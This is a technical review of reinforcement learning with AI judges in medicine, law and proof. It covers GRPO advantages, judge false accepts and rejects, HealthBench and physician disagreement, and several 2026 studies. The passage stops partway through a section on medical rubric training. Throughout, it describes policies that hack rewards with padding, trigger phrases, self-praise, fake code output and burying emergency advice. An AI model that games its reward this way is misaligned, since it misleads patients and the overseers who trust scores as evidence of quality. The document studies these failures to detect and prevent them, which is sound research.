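# Reinforcement learning against AI judges that experts would overrule: medicine, law and mathematical proof

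## How an AI judge supplies the reward, and what it means for experts to overrule it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. A procedure scores the answer with a number, the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. This is simplest where a program can check the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the final answer to mathematics problems with a definite result in a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming tasks, it ran the model's code against test cases. The company did not use neural reward models (networks trained to predict how good an answer is) for these reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward while the quality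 of its answers stays flat or falls.

In much professional work, a program can't grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. An explanation of a diagnosis can name the right disease but omit the symptom that should send the patient to hospital, and many differently worded explanations might be good. A legal analysis has to pick the governing rule and apply it to the facts, and two competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions by sound reasoning. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but judging whether it supports the argument requires reading it. In mathematical proof, a problem that begins "show that" already states its conclusion, so the whole value of the answer lies in the steps. A proof assistant such as Lean can check those steps only after someone has translated them from prose into a formal language. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*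 (2026) observes that even when a problem has a numerical answer, a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the reasoning that led to it.

Developers can supply the reward with an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score from 1 to 10. It can also use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that one task, and mark each criterion as met or not met. Evaluators had used rubrics to grade finished models for some time before Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them as the training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their medical training set has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote the criteria, working from reference answers that stood in for expert guidance.

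### One training step

One prompt from that set is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man of 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer warns against correcting the whole deficit at once and recommends about 150 mEq. Six criteria carry positive weights: applying the formula (5 points), recommending about 150 mEq over four hours (5), explaining why the first correction is only partial (4), showing the calculation (3), using the patient's data accurately (3) and interpreting the base deficit (2). A seventh, a pitfall with a weight of −1, is not discussed here.

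In the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues the policy, a model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini acted as the training judge, meaning the AI judge whose scores are the reward. When it marks every criterion separately, the reward is the share of available points that the answer earns:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

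Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equals 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. The paper also reports a variant that did somewhat better, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single overall mark. The weighted sum remains the usual choice elsewhere.

The reward then goes into an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, PPO, trained an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each answer with its siblings. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

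$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much the policy can change in one step. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the policy writes only four answers to the bicarbonate question and the judge gives each one the right mark.

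| Answer | Criteria met | Points out of 22 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All six | 22 | 1.00 | +1.29 |
| No safe dose | All except the 150 mEq recommendation | 17 | 0.77 | +0.51 |
| Calculation only | Formula, working, patient data | 11 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Data only | Patient data, base deficit | 5 | 0.23 | −1.37 |

The answer with no safe dose explains at length that only part of the 780 mEq should be given at first, but never states how much, which was the question. Training still makes this answer more likely because its score is above the group average of 0.625. If the policy had not written the complete answer, the other three would average 0.50, and the answer without a dose would have the highest advantage in the group, +1.22. Basic GRPO also applies the advantage equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so a poor sentence in a well-rewarded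 answer is reinforced as much as the good ones around it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that the advantage depends entirely on an answer's value relative to its peers. A judging error therefore steers training only if it favours some answers over others. If the judge wrongly credits the same criterion in all sixteen answers, each reward rises by the same amount and subtracting the mean removes the increase. The error does no direct harm, but the model also learns nothing from that criterion.

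Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the judge's errors. If the judge gives fifteen answers the same reward and mistakenly gives a sixteenth a higher one, the sixteenth answer's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, however small the difference in reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a general bias in which a group split seven to one gets larger advantages than an evenly split group, although the model can learn more from the evenly split prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division and uses the raw difference from the mean.

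### Where the judge and the experts part

The judge–expert gap consists of the cases in which the AI judge and qualified specialists reach different verdicts on the same output. A false accept is an output or criterion that the judge credits and the experts reject. In the bicarbonate example, the judge might read "correct the acidosis cautiously, in stages" and mark the 150 mEq criterion as met. The answer without a dose would then earn 1.00 and have the same +0.96 advantage as the complete answer, so training would not favor the answer that names a safe amount. A false reject is an output or criterion that the judge rejects and the experts accept. For example, an answer that recommends three 50 mEq ampoules spread over four hours gives the right dose, but a judge looking for the figure 150 might miss it.

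Both terms apply to single criteria and to whole answers, and the results can differ between the two levels. In the table above, the judge made no mistake on any criterion, yet a physician could reasonably reject the answer that earned 0.77. A judge's accuracy on individual criteria therefore does not show that experts would endorse the answers it rewards.

Some of the gap comes from the judge misapplying a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this kind of error by keeping the prompt, answer and rubric the same and changing only the judge. Typical mistakes are crediting a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one part, reading in a claim that the answer never states, and accepting the right general topic in place of the specific point. They use a reference panel of three AI judges that were not used in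 training and come from different companies, so the errors they count are disagreements with stronger models, not with physicians.

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would reproduce the rubric's flaws. The bicarbonate criteria reward answers for including certain statements, but none of them concerns potassium, which bicarbonate treatment can lower to a dangerous level. An answer could meet every criterion, add that nobody needs to check the patient's potassium, and still get full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues look for such omissions by asking strong AI judges to compare answers without a rubric and checking whether their preference reverses.

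The remaining source is the addition. The rubric may contain the critical criterion, and the judge may mark it correctly as unmet, and the answer can still recover most of its reward elsewhere. Raising the weight helps only in proportion: with the safe dose at 10 points instead of 5, the answer that lacks it still earns 17 of 27, or 0.63. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out why a policy would drift towards such answers. If $p_j$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $j$, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

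$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

so an increase in $p_j$ is worth the same whether it took difficult clinical reasoning or a stock phrase. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can carry equal weight, and the policy can produce the reminder almost at will. The paper is careful to call this an argument about the objective and not a proof of where training ends up.

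In practice the sources mix. The same paper reproduces a reply in which a trained policy, responding to an emergency, first advises calling 911 after 2,165 characters. The advice is present, so a judge that credits it may have read the reply correctly. The training rubric had no criterion against putting it so late, and the policy could still earn points for the surrounding material.

### HealthBench and the fallibility of a single expert

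Most of the medical experiments rely on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 simulated health conversations that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. The model under test answers the last message in each conversation. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries to write a rubric for every conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total according to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2025). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, so a fabricated clinical detail can lower it. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, reports that 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% quality of communication and 4% following instructions. Because completeness is the largest category, a model can gain a good deal by learning to say more.

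The HealthBench Consensus subset is especially relevant to disagreement between AI judges and experts because its criteria are the closest thing in the benchmark to a collective medical opinion about what a reply must get right. It covers 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria for critical behaviours, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. A criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of the physicians consulted agreed that it belonged there.

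Physicians wrote the criteria, but an AI judge normally applies them. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Other groups use different judges, and scores can differ. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini to grade 250 conversations and found that OpenAI's o1 model failed 20% of consensus criteria, whereas OpenAI had reported 8%. The smaller sample and separate implementation may explain part of the difference.

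Gunjal and colleagues' main result is that their best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's 1-to-10 marks alone. This result is limited because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and marked the test answers. Their comparison of rubric sources has the same limitation but is more informative about expert input. On 1,000 held-out conversations, policies trained on physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%, those trained on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, and those trained on rubrics written without any reference scored 32.0%.

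Replacing the AI judge with a physician would not settle every case, because physicians also disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave on the consensus criteria. In 22.5% of cases, physicians split over whether the same answer met the same criterion. A few unusually harsh or lenient graders do not explain this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The splits fell mostly on borderline answers, but this is partly because the analysis used the same marks to measure answer quality. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself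 was uncertain.

Experts also disagree on tasks other than grading chatbots. The same paper cites a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormal cells. In another study, pathologists who read the same borderline slides twice agreed with their own earlier reading in 53% of cases.

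Two physicians marking the same HealthBench case disagree about 22% of the time, so a physician used as the judge would appear to be wrong in roughly one case in five when compared with one other physician. A single dissenting specialist is therefore weak evidence that the judge wrongly accepted an answer. Rejection by several specialists who grade independently is much stronger evidence. HealthBench often can't provide it, because 94.1% of the cases in the analysis have exactly two graders, and when those two disagree there is no majority to compare the judge with.

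## Estimating before training how far a judge's errors will spread

If several physicians independently grade a sample of answers and agree on which ones are good, a developer can count how often the AI judge reaches the same verdict. This agreement rate is a common measure of a judge's quality, but it poorly predicts what training will do because it depends on how many good answers the sample contains and does not show which bad answers the judge accepts.

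### One judge, two policies

Take a judge that accepts 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and a policy that writes 1,000 answers. If 600 of them are good, the judge accepts 570 good answers and 40 bad ones. It agrees with the physicians on 930 answers (93%), and 6.6% of the answers it rewards are bad. A weaker policy, or the same policy on harder questions, might write only 20 good answers in 1,000. The judge then accepts 19 of those and 98 bad ones. Agreement is still 90%, but 84% of the rewarded answers are bad. If $g$ is the share of good outputs,

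$$\text{agreement} = 0.95\,g + 0.90\,(1-g), \qquad \text{bad share of rewarded outputs} = \frac{0.10\,(1-g)}{0.95\,g + 0.10\,(1-g)}$$

Agreement barely changes because the weaker policy writes many bad answers, and the judge correctly rejects most of them. A judge that rejected everything would reach 98% agreement on this policy's answers, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

The second case is worse than it looks because GRPO compares answers within a group. A group of eight answers from the weaker policy has an 85% chance of containing no good ones. If the judge's errors are independent, it accepts at least one of eight bad answers 57% of the time. So in 48% of all groups, the only answers that earn a reward are bad.

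The size of the push also depends on the group. When the reward is 1 or 0 and the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

In a group of eight answers, a false accept therefore gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, if the judge rejects the other seven. If the judge accepts seven, each accepted answer gets about 0.38, a seventh as much, and the rejected one gets −2.65. (Software that divides by the sample standard deviation gives 2.47 and 0.35 for accepted answers in the two cases.) So a false accept has the largest effect on hard prompts, and a false reject on easy ones.

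### When an imperfect judge is good enough

A policy whose rewards go mostly to bad answers won't necessarily get worse if the judge's errors are random. Each bad answer from the weaker policy has the same 10% chance of a reward, regardless of its content, while a good answer has a 95% chance. In a group of 1,000 answers, 20 of them good, the average reward is 0.117 and the standard deviation 0.32, so good answers have an average advantage of +2.59 and bad ones −0.05. The 98 bad answers rewarded by chance gain, but the other 882 lose slightly more in total. With a perfect judge the good answers would average +7.0, so the errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it.

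*Rate or Fate?* (2026) turns this into a general result for GRPO and similar methods. The direction of training depends on a single number, the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones:

$$J = \text{true-accept rate} - \text{false-accept rate}$$

Accuracy improves as long as $J$ is above zero, and the judge's errors mainly affect how fast it improves. The judge in the example has $J = 0.85$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a judge by its false-accept and false-reject rates, and uses them to correct the reward. The corrections improved reasoning with both synthetic errors and those of real judges. But the two rates describe a judge completely only if its errors don't depend on the answer's content.

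Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give experimental evidence that training can tolerate some errors in the reward. They trained models to write short Python programs, where unit tests give a nearly error-free reward, and deliberately corrupted that reward. In their main experiment they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers with probability $p$, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and scored it with error-free tests on 90 others. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 reached without corruption at every tested error rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval for the change in score at the 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a noticeable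 loss.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it changes the sign of every advantage in the group but not the size. With an error rate of $p$, the advantages are on average $(1-2p)$ times what they should be, so a 20% error rate still leaves 60% of the signal. Errors in individual answers disturb the ranking within a group and appear to do more harm. With a 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 0.883 when they reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed all the results of single answers and 0.852 when they reversed single test results, compared with 0.884 with no errors. Some of these figures come from only two runs.

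Their experiment closest to medicine or law replaces the unit tests with an AI judge that reads the program and predicts whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. A larger share of what the small judge accepted was wrong, but part of that may result from the policy's decline. As in the calculation above, the bad share of rewarded outputs grows when good outputs become scarce, even if the judge doesn't change. With one run per judge, the experiment cannot separate this effect from the small judge's own errors.

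Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold for a judge's accuracy or robustness to persistent biases, which their random flips leave out. Persistent biases are a large exception for anyone training against an AI judge, because the judge brings the same weaknesses to every answer. If it wrongly accepts an answer once, it will probably do so again.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

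With the weaker policy and a false-accept rate still at 10%, the 98 bad answers the judge accepts might all share a feature. For example, they might end with a confident statement that the recommendation follows current guidelines, and the judge might accept every bad answer that ends this way. Agreement would still be 90% and $J$ would still be 0.85, but bad answers with this ending would earn a reward every time, compared with 95% of the time for good answers. In a large group, their advantage would be +2.75, against +2.59 for good answers and −0.36 for all other bad answers. The policy also already writes them five times as often as good answers. Training would therefore spread the ending quickly, and the judge's false-accept rate would climb from 10% towards 100%.

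In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on an artificial task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They used an exact checker for the true score and added errors to the reward by rule. Without errors, their two policies (Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B) improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy.

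Systematic false accepts did more damage, and how much depended on what triggered them. When the reward also went to answers within a fixed distance of the right one, almost every answer earned it by about step 50, so the policy had little left to learn from it and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the reward went to any answer containing "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word but still did mostly sound arithmetic. It also stopped improving, but its accuracy didn't collapse. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output instead of doing the calculation.

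To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure how the answers that contain a trigger $t$ compare with the rest when the true checker scores them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers with the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage a perfect judge would have given. In runs with many different three-word triggers, common triggers led to collapse when $C(t)$ was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C(t)$ mostly died out before the policy could exploit them. Both a trigger's frequency and its $C(t)$ can be measured on the starting policy if someone can supply the true verdicts.

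One of their comparisons shows that choosing the judge with the lower error rate can lead to worse policies. They took the rule that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer and changed it to accept only those above it or only those below it. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because the rule steadily pushed answers in one direction.

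Systematic false rejects turned out to be much less harmful than false accepts. If a judge refuses one kind of good answer, the policy can still earn the reward with another kind, whereas a false accept rewards it for a wrong answer. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues refused every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector, and both then learned the arithmetic, though later. But the policy must have some way to get a correct answer accepted. If a judge refuses every answer in some branch of medicine, the policy learns nothing about that branch.

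### How the reward can rise while quality falls

Researchers usually picture the damage as an over-optimisation curve, which plots measured reward and true quality against the amount of training. Both rise at first, but later quality levels off and then declines while the reward keeps rising. The curve goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022). They used one learned reward model as a synthetic "gold" standard in place of the truth, optimised against another, and measured how the gap between the two widened as optimisation went on. Their reward models gave continuous scores.

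Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens with a judge that only accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the judge accepts, which is the average reward, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the reward has gone up by 10 points and the share of correct outputs has fallen from 45% to 42%. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls whenever

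$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the judge accepts more outputs overall.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how closely the policy's weights tie together three groups of outputs: correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that group more likely. Write $d = \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G$ for the difference between the direction that favours accepted errors and the one that favours correct outputs. The wrong share of accepted outputs then rises exactly when

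$$d^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert d\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that turn rejected answers into correct ones favour accepted errors even more. Greater length might do this in medicine, because a longer reply is more likely to contain the right advice, but length benefits padding more than sound reasoning. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions are fixed, so it moves the policy further towards errors that already make up much of the rewarded output. When $q$ is small, a negative first term can outweigh the second, which is a reason to look for accepted errors early.

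Moya and colleagues also prove that the records of training cannot reveal the problem by themselves. Imagine two worlds with the same judge and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Since the reward depends only on the judge, both worlds produce the same prompts, answers, scores and weight updates. No program that relies on these records alone can tell the worlds apart, however complete the records are. The proof covers an idealised form of training, with exact gradients and a judge that never rejects a correct answer. It also leaves room for anyone with outside knowledge of what a correct answer is, which is why checks by specialists can help in ways that more logging can't. (The same authors use such checks to correct the reward, a method that belongs with the remedies discussed later.)

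### Four experiments with a separate measure of quality

#### False accepts in ordinary code tests

Errors in a checker that people already use may do less harm than deliberately planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two rewards on the same 250 Python tasks. One used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through, and the other used a set of about 105 generated tests. The original tests accept the same wrong program every time, so results about random noise don't cover their errors. Neither reward used an AI judge. Zhang set the main predictions in advance and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct five times with each reward, for 400 steps.

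On new problems, policies trained with the stronger tests still finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the share of false accepts stayed level from the first training steps. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. In an analysis not planned in advance, 47.57% of the 2,821 rewarded false accepts proved to be real bugs, and the rest came from faults or quirks in the tests.

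A plausible explanation is that these false accepts had little in common. A program that passes three weak tests for one task is useless for the next, so the policy had no single behavior to learn that would earn reward across tasks. An AI judge that rewards a tone or a stock phrase in every answer would give it one. Zhang's models were also small and the training short, so the result doesn't rule out later growth.

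The experiment did support auditing before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count was a good predictor of which tasks would later give the model undeserved reward (rank correlation 0.80). It did not predict any final damage, but there was hardly any.

#### An exact check on the reasons

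Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an artificial task in which a program can check the reasons for an answer exactly. The policy explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, citing features such as the user's role or the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can compute every minimal set of features that settles a decision. It gives each explanation a score that combines how many of the cited features matter with how much of a sufficient reason the explanation covers.

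The researchers weakened this check in seven ways. Before training, they measured each weakened check's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each weakened check for 150 steps. The policy's exact score before training was 0.731.

| Reward during training | Selection error before training | Exact score after training (one or two runs) |
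|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% random error in reading each feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| 15% random error | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random error | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coverage of the reasons only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

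The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two checks that ignored irrelevant citations. In one run, an explanation late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. On new cases, that run's policy scored 0.940 under the weakened check, while its exact score was 0.667. Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all answers in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing.

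Selection error alone doesn't account for the table. The check for sufficient features did about as much damage as 30% random error, although its selection error was a third lower. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore distinguish optimistic checks, which on average score explanations too high, from pessimistic ones, which score them too low. For the loss relative to exact training they fit

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

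where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps in which the answers in a group differ in reward. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic check did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the policy.

These constants aren't reliable enough for planning, because they were fitted after the first set of runs and didn't hold in a second software framework. In ten runs in the second framework, the check for sufficient features caused a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 points, compared with about 0.22 in the first set. Optimistic checks again did more harm, but five planned attempts to explain why the losses were smaller failed.

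Pessimism has drawbacks, as the rows with 15% and 30% random error show. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and others that put random errors into grade-school mathematics and found false rejects more damaging than false accepts. False rejects seem to do less damage than false accepts when the policy can learn to avoid them, which it cannot do when they are random.

One of the seven weakened checks used an AI judge, Claude Haiku, to identify the cited features, and it did no measurable harm. The policy reached 0.865, about the same as with exact training. In an audit on the training cases, the judge had a selection error of 0.090 and was slightly pessimistic. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and listing which features a text cites is much easier than judging a diagnosis.

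#### Known biases planted in a judge

For open-ended answers nobody has an exact check. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with a test environment called CHERRL. It takes an AI judge's ordinary rubric score and adds a bonus when a second judge detects a chosen feature:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

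where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main runs $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the bonus alone was as large as the score the authors used as their threshold for a successful answer. The policy sees only the sum, but the experimenters can follow the two parts separately. "Unbiased" means only that the score lacks the planted bonus, since it is still an AI judge's opinion and has whatever faults that judge has.

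Wang and colleagues added four biases, one at a time, to training on medical conversations from HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. Each bias gave a bonus for one feature, which was particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed format or self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B was used for both judges. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. It did not appear with blessings in instruction following or with the fixed format in HealthBench, perhaps because the policy hardly ever produced them there.

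In the HealthBench runs, hacking began at step 68 for blessings, 91 for particular words and 460 for self-praise. The authors connect this delay to an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps: the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Self-praise had odds ratios of 0.57 in HealthBench and 0.53 in instruction following, so learning to answer well initially discouraged it. Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones spread much sooner. A judge's bias towards a feature that good answers often contain may therefore cause trouble first, and it is also hard to spot by reading a few answers.

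The cost on HealthBench depended on the bias. The policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. With a planted bias it ended at 44.4 when the bonus went to particular words, 43.2 when it went to blessings and 36.1 when it went to self-praise. Only self-praise left the policy worse than before training. In the other two runs a developer would have seen a small improvement over the starting model and might have been satisfied with it. (Later sections cover exploitation of medical judges without planted biases.)

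The paper also describes an AI agent that reads the training prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores and estimates when hacking began. Its best version found all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average, with most of the error in one run. This is consistent with the proof that training records are insufficient, because the agent also uses outside knowledge. For example, it can recognise that self-praise is irrelevant to a medical answer. Recognising a plausible but wrong dose would be a harder test.

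### Predicting which loophole training will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and repairing all of them before training is rarely practical. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose ranking them by exposure, the number of rewards per training step that a bad pattern can be expected to earn:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-accept rate for that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 63% of the time has an exposure of 6.5. If the judge accepts it only 13% of the time, the exposure is 1.3. If the starting policy never produces the pattern, the exposure is zero, even if the judge often accepts the pattern in tests.

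The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a rule-based checker could mark as right or wrong. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its possible shortcuts were 14 kinds of worthless reply known to fool some judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim to be correct. The setting is artificial in an important way, because the researchers first taught the policy to produce these replies at controlled rates. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy showed any of the patterns, too few for training to pick up.

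They then ran 36 training runs with seven AI judges. A loophole took hold in 12 of them, and the first to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. Picking the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have been right in 6 of the 12, and picking the pattern that the policy wrote most often would have been right in 2. In six further runs they taught the policy only two patterns, arranged so that exposure and one of these simpler predictors gave different forecasts. Exposure was right in all six. In four runs they blocked one pattern by rule, and the forecast made before training was right in three.

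The judges' overall accuracy did not predict whether training would exploit a loophole. Of two related judges, the model exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge graded ordinary answers better but accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, as the arithmetic of the advantage would suggest. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so a successful trick was worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard ones. A second score takes this into account. If $q_0$ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts, the expected push towards a pattern is

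$$\hat{p}\;\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0\,(1-q_0)}}$$

The score is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. On the 24 main runs with the original four judges, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In one of the blocked-pattern runs, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure had a 30% false-accept rate, barely above the 26% average for all answers, and it never spread.

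Lyu and colleagues started with a list of known tricks and a checker that could recognise each one. A developer applying the formula to medicine or law would first have to discover the patterns, and would need specialists to establish how often the judge wrongly accepts them. Rare patterns also require large samples, since 100 answers will often contain no example of something the policy does 1% of the time.

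Even a good forecast covers only the first loophole that the policy exploits. In several runs a second pattern later overtook the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, being accepted no longer gives it much advantage, and the policy can shift to a more reliable pattern that it still occasionally produces. In the two runs where the authors blocked the pattern that had originally come first, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Estimates from the starting policy therefore go out of date during training, and a developer has to repeat them on outputs from the current checkpoint.

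## Medicine: answers credited for criteria they do not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the judge's errors throughout training on medical questions. Every 25 steps, their panel of three stronger AI judges marked the policy's current answers again on each criterion. This showed how much of the reward the policy had just gained was for things its answers did not contain.

### The same training with a weak judge and a strong one

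The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, each with a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Another 1,391 prompts were for testing. The policy wrote sixteen answers per prompt and went through the training set five times. Two runs differed only in the training judge, which was weak in one and strong in the other. A second pair of experiments used science questions.

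To choose the judges, they had several candidates mark the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical prompts and compared the marks with the majority vote of the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly refused 6.8%. The strong judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%, wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly refused 3.2%. GPT-4o-mini is still a reasonable choice, because it is cheap, Gunjal and colleagues used it as their training judge, and another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of criteria.

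These percentages are shares of all criteria, and the untrained policy met only about 29% of the criteria on a similar sample. If that rate holds here, the weak judge credited roughly 32 or 33 of every hundred criteria, about 10 of them wrongly. So nearly a third of its credits were false accepts before training began, compared with about a sixth for the strong judge.

### Counting the wrong credits that training adds

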